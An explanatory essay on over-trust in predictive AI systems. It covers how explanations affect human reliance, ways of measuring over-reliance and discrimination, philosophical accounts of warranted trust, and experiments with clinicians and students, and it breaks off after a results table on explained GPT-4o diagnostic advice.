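# Over-trust in predictive systems: how explanations cause it, and the case for warranted distrust

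## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust in a predictive system means trusting it more than its trustworthiness justifies. A predictive system is software that outputs a prediction, score, classification or recommended answer for a person to use in making a decision. For example, a judge reads a risk assessment before setting bail, a recruiter sees a ranking of applicants, and a doctor receives a suggested diagnosis. Each of them can follow the output or override it.

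Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a typical case. Hospitals have long used bedside scores that apply fixed thresholds to a few measurements. Newer systems follow changes in a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and records, and according to the review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, they can detect a pattern before any conventional threshold is crossed. Suppose such a system shows a 70% risk for a patient who looks well. The doctor can start treatment or wait, but can't tell from the number alone whether this is one of the cases the system gets wrong.

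Developers therefore often add an explanation, meaning information that appears with an output to convey why the system produced it or why it is right. (Transparency is the wider practice of disclosing how a system works, and explaining single outputs is one form of it.) Explanations take several forms:

- A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. For the sepsis patient it might list a rising heart rate as counting towards the alarm and a normal blood pressure as counting against it. With images, the usual version is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered most.
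- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, together with how they turned out.
- A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would have changed the output: with a heart rate ten beats lower, no alarm.
- A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences. Nowadays a language model usually generates it.

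Most of these are local, in that they concern one output. A global explanation describes the system's behaviour as a whole.

### The original hope

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is the best-known early statement of the purpose of explanations. It introduced LIME, a feature attribution method that works on any classifier without access to its internals. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a few features and giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The weights in that linear model are the explanation, and they describe the classifier's behaviour only for inputs close to the original.

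"Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a doctor reviewing a model's prediction that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor has knowledge of flu that the model lacks, and can compare the listed reasons with that knowledge to decide whether to trust this particular prediction.

The researchers also tested the idea on people, using a classifier they had deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible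 cue rose from 12 to 25. Here explanations reduced unwarranted trust, as hoped. But the conditions were favourable, because the flaw was easy to see once highlighted, the students knew what a spurious correlation was, and they were judging a whole model rather than deciding case by case. The study also had no control group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations.

In another example from the same paper, an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and the explanation pointed to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier even if its top answer is wrong, because it shows the classifier behaving reasonably. That may be fair as a comment on the classifier in general, but the explanation also gives someone who has to decide whether this guitar is electric a reason to accept a mistake.

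Discussions of trust in predictive systems conflate two aims: helping people tell good predictions from bad ones, and getting people to accept predictions at all. This still happens in medicine. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, from late 2025, describes explanations as a proposed way to increase users' trust, then questions their supposed advantages. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* instead cites an earlier review for the view that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. Philosophers would call such trust warranted, meaning that the system's actual trustworthiness causes it.

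### Trust and reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system, and reliance is acting on its output. Researchers measure trust by asking people about their attitudes, and reliance by observing their behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, treats trust as something that guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. It distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting its capabilities.

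The attitude and the behaviour can come apart. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence enter the picture. A hurried doctor may follow an alarm she doubts. A confident one may overrule a system she thinks well of. Ratings of trust can also shift without the person knowing why. In an experiment with 48 physicians, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, mean rated trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 as the system's reliability declined over four blocks of cases, yet only six participants reported noticing the decline. (Low trust is not yet distrust, which takes a negative view of the system and not just the lack of a positive one.)

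Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Discrimination is a user's ability to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. Its simplest measure is the rate at which the user accepts right outputs minus the rate at which the user accepts wrong ones. The difference is zero for a user who accepts everything and for one who decides by tossing a coin.

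Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's cues replace one's own search for information, a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes from Mosier and colleagues. It covers errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment on prescribing software, found both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without decision support.

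Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in 2015 for people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* compares their definition with later ones, some of which cover any basic disapproval of algorithms. Seeing an algorithm err made people less willing to use it, even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error, as *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts. The tendency is not universal, and Logg and colleagues, discussed in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect was weaker when the alternative was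 their own judgement. A 2026 paper, *The guarded engagement loop*, concludes that reactions to algorithmic error vary more with task and context than the first studies implied. An explanation that pushes users towards acceptance helps those who are averse to algorithms but harms those who are complacent.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The obvious test of an explanation, whether people make more correct decisions with it than without it, can be misleading.

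In a hypothetical case, a user makes 1,000 decisions, each with two possible answers, with help from a system that is right 80% of the time. The user accepts 80% of the system's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. Accepting 640 of the 800 right outputs gives 640 correct decisions. Rejecting 120 of the 200 wrong outputs gives another 120, because the only other answer is the right one. The user therefore makes 760 correct decisions, or 76%.

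Suppose an explanation makes every output more convincing and raises both rates by ten points. The user then makes 720 correct decisions when the output is right and 100 when it is wrong, so accuracy rises to 82%. But over-reliance has risen from 40% to 50%, and the gap between the rates is still 40 points, so the user is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If a different explanation led the user to accept 85% of right outputs and 25% of wrong ones, accuracy would be 83%, only one point higher, but the user would accept half as many wrong outputs.

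| Explanation | Accepts right outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76% |
| Makes every output more convincing | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% |
| Helps to tell right from wrong | 85% | 25% | 60 points | 83% |
| Mostly makes wrong outputs convincing | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 77% |

In the last row, the explanation makes the user worse at judging the system, yet accuracy still rises by a point.

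The general rule is short. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *r* the rate at which the user accepts right outputs, and *w* the rate at which the user accepts wrong ones. The user's accuracy is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). If an explanation raises *r* by *a* and *w* by *b*, accuracy changes by

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

If it raises both by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*, which is positive for any system better than chance. A rise in average accuracy is therefore not proof that the added trust is warranted, since indiscriminate persuasion also produces one. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because accuracy rises as long as *b* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *a*. That factor is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

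One might reply that 82% is better than 76%, however it came about. If all mistakes cost the same and the system stays as good as it is, that reply is correct. It fails when accepting a wrong output does much more damage than rejecting a right one: in the example, an explanation that raises both rates equally does net harm once the damage is more than four times as great. It also fails when people see only the hard cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received the 122 test items on which the model had low confidence, and the model was right on just 46 of them. With *p* at 38%, the sign of (2*p* − 1) flips, and in a two-choice task indiscriminate persuasion would lower accuracy. (With more than two possible answers the rule is only a guide, because rejecting a wrong output no longer guarantees the right one.)

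Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result for a user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. That user's expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of outputs accepted, with the same slope of 2*p* − 1, and reaches its maximum, the system's own accuracy, when the user accepts everything. With a 70% accurate system, such a user has an expected accuracy of 58% when accepting seven outputs in ten and 70% when accepting all ten. Over 100 decisions with a 60% accurate system, a user who blindly accepts 95% of outputs still has about a 31% chance of beating the system, so researchers running a small experiment could mistake luck for a successful partnership.

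Discrimination can also be measured using signal detection theory, the standard account of how people separate signals from noise. It distinguishes sensitivity from response bias, a general leaning towards one answer. The usual sensitivity scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the user with rates of 90% and 50% scores slightly higher than the user with 80% and 40% (1.28 against 1.09). The objection to average accuracy still holds on this scale. If the second user's sensitivity stays fixed but they lean further towards acceptance until they accept 90% of right outputs, their acceptance of wrong ones rises to about 57%, yet their accuracy improves from 76% to 80.5%.

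### Counting reliance in experiments

Accuracy remains the most common measure even in research on appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

Over-reliance is hard to count because a person who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake unaided. Most experiments (20 of those 22) therefore ask for an answer both before and after showing the system's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the informative cases are those in which either the user's first answer or the system's advice is right and the other is wrong. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is under-reliance.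 *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two cruder before-and-after measures, which record how much people rely on a system but not whether they should. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a numerical scale.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the software's output may make them cling to that answer. It also differs from practice in many workplaces, where nobody writes down a judgement before seeing the output.

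Papers also define over-reliance differently. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), it means any failure to correct a wrong prediction. For Schoeffer and colleagues, a user over-relies by accepting a larger share of outputs than the system gets right. In the table, the user without an explanation accepts 72% of outputs from a system that is right 80% of the time. This user under-relies by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition but over-relies by the first, because they accept two in every five wrong outputs.

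Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take this sort of conflict as a sign that the case-by-case definition is faulty. That definition judges decisions with hindsight. If a system is right nine times out of ten in cases that look like the present one, and the user's own guess is right only half the time, accepting the system's output is sensible even when that output turns out to be wrong. They instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the user's answer and the system's, and always picks the one more likely to be correct. Part of a real user's shortfall comes from following the system too often or too rarely. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. They calculate this loss by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the system exactly as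 often as the user does. This method gives a better account of what a user could have done, but it requires more data, including the user's unaided answers, and most published experiments report the simpler rates.

Those simpler rates still reveal far more than an average does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI assistant to people who were checking factual claims on which the model had low confidence. Some presentations helped most when the assistant was right and hurt most when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy was no higher than that of people working without the assistant. Showing only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the assistant had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% against 61.5%, which was not a reliable difference.

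## The argument that trust is worth having only when deserved

Counting the acceptance of wrong outputs as a failure assumes that more trust is not automatically better. The British moral philosopher Onora O'Neill defended that view about trust in people and institutions before researchers applied it to software. "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust," O'Neill (2013) wrote in *How to trust intelligently*. In her view, sensible people want to place their trust and mistrust where they belong. She considers trust well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand.

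O'Neill had earlier observed, in her Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), that British institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever while people reported trusting them less. She argued that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it, and that large amounts of unsorted information make this harder. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, she also objects to opinion polls that measure how much people trust a profession but not whether it deserves their trust. Such polls are useful to advertisers and political parties but of little help to someone deciding whom to trust. An average trust rating for a diagnostic system likewise doesn't show whether the system deserves trust.

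Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People trust others in order to get something they can't easily secure alone, such as care, advice or a correct answer.
2. Trusting involves lowering one's guard, which leaves a person exposed if the other party fails.
3. A trustworthy party usually delivers what people trust it for, and an untrustworthy one often doesn't.
4. So trust is worth having only when it goes to a trustworthy party, and raising trust is an improvement only when the extra trust does too.

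The first two steps follow Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which criticized moral philosophers for almost ignoring trust. Baier points out that nobody can look after everything they value without help, and that anyone in a position to look after a thing can also damage it. She therefore describes trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but not expected ill will.

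The third step depends on what makes a party trustworthy. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought it was self-interest. In his view, you are trustworthy to me if you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to fantasise about them. He wants to keep them and serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin's account seems to capture reliability but leave out something that matters between people.

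The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the conclusion that trust is worth having only when deserved by surveying the benefits of trust. Cooperation, knowledge and personal autonomy all depend on trust, but generally the trust has to be justified. For example, people can know their date of birth by trusting whoever told them, but not if they were told a lie.

"Only" is still a little too strong. A patient in an emergency room may benefit from trusting the staff simply because trust keeps her calm, whatever the quality of her treatment. But that benefit counts for little when a doctor or judge is deciding about somebody else. Trustworthiness is also not enough to make trust good. Exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust too, as Baier notes, and destroying that trust can be right. A landlord might use a highly accurate system to find the tenants who are easiest to intimidate, and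 it would be better if he did not believe its predictions.

### Warranted trust and the causal test

The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) records that the norm that trust should rest on trustworthiness was common in the field. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) had already defined both terms in a way experimenters could use. On its account, trust in a system always concerns a contract, which is something particular the user expects of the system, such as accurate predictions or equal treatment of racial groups. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they perceive it as trustworthy in that respect and accept being vulnerable to what it does. By this definition, someone who sees no risk is not trusting the system, so experimenters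 learn nothing about trust by asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a well-funded developer who can afford both a good model and an attractive interface. Good models and good interfaces then tend to go together, although neither causes the other. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if someone secretly made its predictions worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Likewise, distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues regard warranted distrust as useful because it lets people work with a system despite its flaws.

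The definition suggests an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

When researchers change a system's reliability, the size of the resulting change in users' trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted. The experiment in which physicians worked with a steadily less reliable diagnostic system comes close to this design. Their trust ratings fell, which suggests that the system's performance was causing at least some of their trust.

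Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a causal link between a system's quality and a user's trust does not determine how much trust is right. If acceptance is a rough gauge of trust, a doctor might accept 95% of a system's outputs when it is 90% accurate and 90% of them when its accuracy falls to 60%. Her trust responds to the system's quality, but in the second case it is far too high. Another doctor might accept 80% of the outputs of an 80% accurate system purely because he likes the display, so his level of trust seems right only by luck. Requiring trust to respond to quality also assumes that users can find out how well the system is doing, and often they can't. A doctor who treats a patient after a sepsis alarm may never learn whether the patient would have recovered without treatment, so however careful she is, she has little evidence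 for adjusting her trust.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, and requires the user to understand how the system actually reached its output and to find that this matches their own idea of how it should. For example, someone who thinks the number of commas in a text is irrelevant will trust a text classifier more on learning that it ignores commas. A lay person who has no idea what good reasoning in the field looks like therefore can't have intrinsic trust in a model, even a simple, fully visible one. A misleading explanation can't produce intrinsic trust either, because the user is then approving of reasoning the system didn't use.

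Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or performance on a test set. Explanations matter mainly for intrinsic trust, which may be why developers find them attractive, since most users can't run an evaluation but can read a list of reasons.

An explanation can be valuable even when the system performs poorly overall. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit model that does no better than chance but is more often right about some groups of applicants than others. Suppose it is right about 90% of the applicants in one half and 10% in the other, for an overall accuracy of 50%. A loan officer who learned from an explanation which half was which could follow the model on the first group, do the opposite on the second, and be right 90% of the time.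 Her confidence is justified because she can see where the model succeeds and where it fails.

### Trust as not monitoring

Ferrario and Loi reply that in such a case the explanation has improved how a person uses the model, not the model itself. They think much of the confusion about explanations and trust comes from not distinguishing the two.

They start from a philosophical tradition in which to trust someone is to rely on them without checking up on them. A doctor may rely on a system this way with no view about whether it is trustworthy, perhaps because she has no time to check. They call this simple trust. In reflective trust, she believes the system is trustworthy but still checks it. In paradigmatic trust, the full form, she believes it is trustworthy and relies on it without checking. Her freedom to choose also matters. A doctor whose hospital forbids her to question the system,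 and who wishes she could, is not trusting it. O'Neill likewise holds that when people can't opt out of something, their use of it is poor evidence that they trust it.

On this account, an explanation fosters trust in the full sense only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief then leads the user to monitor the system less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations meet either condition. Explanations don't measure reliability, and testing can measure it without them. And a doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether an output is right is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it. Ferrario and Loi accept that some doctors may check less once they have explanations, but because the explanation doesn't justify the reduced checking, the resulting trust is unjustified. Their example is a physician who stops validating outputs because a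 new feature shows users summary statistics about the training data.

Ferrario and Loi propose considering the patient's trust in the doctor and AI together, instead of the doctor's trust in the AI. Suppose a dermatologist and an image classifier disagree about a skin lesion. The classifier is more accurate than she is on average, so she hesitates to overrule it. A saliency map then shows that the pixels that most influenced the classifier lie far from the lesion. She concludes that it has probably gone wrong and follows her own judgement. The explanation has lowered her trust in this output, but it gives her patient more reason to trust the doctor and classifier together. Ferrario and Loi conclude that patients can have confidence in medical AI only if they can count on some doctors to keep doubting it.

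This is a persuasive account of what explanations could be good for, but it takes evidence to show whether doctors who are given explanations overrule the outputs they should. The dermatologist is a hypothetical case in which the error happens to be visible. In a harder case, the map would highlight the lesion itself and the diagnosis would still be wrong.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber puts her weight on a rope without wondering whether it will hold, and most people treat the ground the same way. This attitude is useful because nobody has time to keep questioning everything they rely on, but it is also dangerous, since people who have stopped asking won't notice when something they trust becomes unreliable.

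Someone can monitor a system without questioning it. A pharmacist may double-check every recommendation because she is required to, yet never seriously consider that one could be wrong. She may also know that the system errs one time in five and still not wonder whether the recommendation in front of her is wrong. A survey question about the system's accuracy would not detect her over-trust. On Nguyen's view, an explanation can either prompt questions or discourage them. The highlighted snow in the wolf and husky experiment led students to ask a question they had not asked before, but a plausible reason can also make further questions seem unnecessary. In some experiments, explanations raised trust regardless of their merit.

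### Bad reasons for trusting a good system

Suppose a nurse trusts an excellent sepsis system because she likes its design. Her trust is well placed by O'Neill's standard, because the system is reliable, but unwarranted by that of Jacovi and colleagues, because she would also trust a bad system with the same design. They accept that her trust need not cause harm, since the system works well.

The two standards give different results only when something changes. The manufacturer may release a faulty update, the hospital may start to admit a different kind of patient, or the nurse may move to a ward that uses a worse product with an equally attractive screen. In each case warranted trust would fall, but the nurse's trust would not. J. Adam Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* helps explain why this matters. It treats trusting as a performance with an aim, building on the work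 of Ernest Sosa, whose standard example is an archer. An arrow that hits the target by luck scores as much as one that hits it through skill, but a lucky hit is no reason to expect the archer to hit the target again. A trustworthy system is enough for a single decision, but someone who will use many systems over a career also needs trust that responds to the difference between good ones and bad ones.

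### Trust that comes before trustworthiness

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they suspect the teenager may abuse the favour, hoping their trust will encourage more responsible behaviour. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It looks like a counterexample to the argument, since the trust seems worth giving before the teenager has earned it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dispute over therapeutic trust. Victoria McGeer holds that such trust can be rational because another person's hope can move someone to live up to it. Philip Pettit proposes a less noble mechanism, in which trust is a sign of esteem and people behave well to keep that esteem. Pamela Hieronymi objects that the usefulness of trusting someone is no evidence that they are trustworthy. She thinks therapeutic trust is less than full trust, and that the person who receives it may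 fairly complain about that. Whoever is right, the teenager benefits only if being trusted makes them trustworthy. The argument is therefore mostly unchanged, except that trustworthiness may come after trust.

A sepsis model makes the same errors whether or not the doctor trusts it. Some systems do change with use, but trust does not improve them. If a developer retrains a system on its users' decisions, every wrong output that a trusting user accepts is recorded as correct, and the users who improve the system are those who overrule its mistakes. Trust can also make a prediction come true. A teacher who believes a forecast that a pupil will fail may give that pupil less attention and so cause the failure. The system's record then improves only because the teacher acted on the forecast.

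The developer of a predictive system may respond to a hospital's confidence by investing in the product. But the developer has less reason to invest if its customers would be confident anyway, and the hospital's patients bear the risk in the meantime.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers reject the question because they think people can rely on machines but can't trust them. The distinction goes back to Baier. Kant's walks were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were depending on his habits rather than his good will towards them. A predictive system has no good will to depend on. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy and dismissed "trustworthy AI" as a marketing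 story. Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI has no emotions and can't bear responsibility for what it does, so what people call trust in AI is really reliance.

Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" is the wrong word for their attitude. This may describe users accurately, but it doesn't show that the attitude makes sense, and Metzinger could answer that these users are confused. Nguyen offers a more fundamental reply. He denies that trust always requires good will, citing the climber's attitude to her rope.

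The argument about deserved trust does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it can be made without the word "trust" or any reference to motives. People rely on a system to reach correct decisions. Relying on it means checking it less, so if it is often wrong, some of its errors will go unnoticed and lead to wrong decisions. Reliance is therefore worth having only where the system is accurate enough.

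This version of the argument is also more exact, because "good enough" means better than the alternative. A doctor working alone at night who would be right about 60% of a certain kind of case does better to follow a system that is right about 70% of them, even though few people would call that system trustworthy. A specialist who would be right about 95% should not defer to a system that is right about 90%, unless she has some sign that the system does better in the case at hand. The ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework follows the same principle.

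The new version leaves out betrayal, which applies to the people who make and sell the system, since they make promises and can deceive. Jacovi and colleagues accordingly classify trust in a system as trust between people when it rests on trust in the developer. Hardin's account fits this relationship well, since a vendor who wants a hospital to renew its contract has a reason to look after the hospital's interests. But the objection to Hardin also applies, because a vendor can keep customers satisfied by making them feel confident, and persuasive explanations are one way to do that. Baier's test for such cases, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the relationship would survive if one party knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. A vendor who counts on attractive explanations to distract doctors from a system's weak points would fail this test.

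### Reliance on a track record alone

Another objection is that trust must be deserved but explanations have little to do with whether it is. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma make this case for medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), using a theory called computational reliabilism. As Ferrario and Loi describe the theory, people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, so people don't need to see how it works. Durán and Nico Formanek, who first developed the theory for computer simulations, listed as evidence testing and validation, checks on whether results hold up under different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

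Much of this is compatible with the argument, since a good record is a source of what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. Ferrario and Loi add that it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable model tested on a little data to an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more cases, and more varied ones. Durán and Jongsma describe transparency in one place as not always necessary and in another as necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi think the first description fits the theory better.

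Philosophers disagree about whether the user must know the system's record. Externalists hold that trust is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the person can't identify that process. Internalists hold that the person must have access to the reasons that justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes difficulties with both views, but notes that it is common sense that people should be able to defend trust that leaves them seriously vulnerable. A doctor could defend trusting a system by citing a regulator's evaluation of it, without an explanation of any output.

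However, a good test record can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues say that the labels must be correct, the test cases must resemble those that users will meet later, and the measure of success must reflect what users care about. The wolf and husky classifier shows why the test cases matter. It would have earned an excellent record on more pictures of wolves in snow and huskies on grass, but failed on a husky in snow. The explanations exposed this problem before any test with huskies in snow did.

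A record also describes a system's performance over many cases, while the user has to decide about one. If a system is right 80% of the time, users can expect four in five outputs to be correct, but they cannot tell from the record which ones are wrong. A more detailed record would help with this. If a developer reports that the system is right 95% of the time when its confidence is high and 55% when it is low, a doctor knows which outputs to check without knowing how the system reasons. Explanations should therefore be compared with a well-calibrated confidence score, and they are worth including only if they help users spot errors that the score would miss.

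## Experiments that add an explanation to a prediction

Researchers can test whether explanations help people spot errors by showing everyone similar predictions, adding explanations for a randomly chosen group, and measuring separately how often people accept correct and incorrect predictions. The gap between the two acceptance rates should widen if the explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but both rates should rise if the explanations only persuade.

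### The first experiments

One of the earliest warnings came from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some people saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave to each feature of the apartment. The models used either two features or eight, and could be badly wrong. The two-feature model overpriced one test apartment by $541,000, or 83%. Seeing the weights did not lead people to follow the model more closely when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its serious mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. If they were right, an explanation can cause over-reliance without increasing trust in the system, by taking up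 attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The researchers chose tasks on which the system was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the system's help than without it, but explanations brought no further improvement.

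In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) found that adding an explanation to a prediction had no effect in either direction. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Half predicted whether someone had a high income, with a system that was right about 84% of the time. The other half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with a system that was right about 69% of the time. Within each half, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw the system's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a short if-then rule that explained it. Everyone made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

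People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The rules didn't change that ability or how often people followed the system overall. Four of the 100 people who saw explanations were more accurate than the system, compared with ten of the 100 who saw only predictions. But Alufaisan and colleagues planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects. Accuracy varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a real gain or loss of two or three points.

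Clinicians might use explanations better than online volunteers do, because they have more relevant knowledge. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' unaided diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them.

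The biased predictions caused the 9.1-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher when explanations accompanied those predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) nevertheless cites the fall in a passage about the harm that explanations can do. The trial is better evidence that explanations failed to help, since clinicians who saw them still didn't recognise that the model was biased.

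An explanation can be correct even when the output it explains is wrong, as when a saliency map highlights the right part of the skin but the diagnosis is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, sometimes with advice alone and sometimes with advice and one of three kinds of explanation. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation misled readers into agreeing with the advice.

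Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct a system's unfair mistakes. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with highlighting on the words that had influenced the system's recommendation. The highlighting did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, and accepted more of the stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. They were reacting to whether the reasons looked acceptable, which is a poor guide to whether a recommendation is right.

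### Explained advice for medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured both effects in more detail in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in China. Each student diagnosed 15 cases from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education, and together they made 3,855 diagnoses. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and was right 73.4% of the time.

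For each case, a student went through three steps:

1. She read the case and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses.
2. She predicted how much more certain she would be after seeing the advice.
3. She saw the advice and divided the points again.

Students drew cards to determine which kind of advice they got. Some received only a recommendation, while others also received the reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count. Within both groups, some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities for more than one. For each set of estimates, students earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and the truth, so they maximised their expected earnings by reporting what they really believed.

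Accuracy here means the probability that a student finally gave to the correct diagnosis:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

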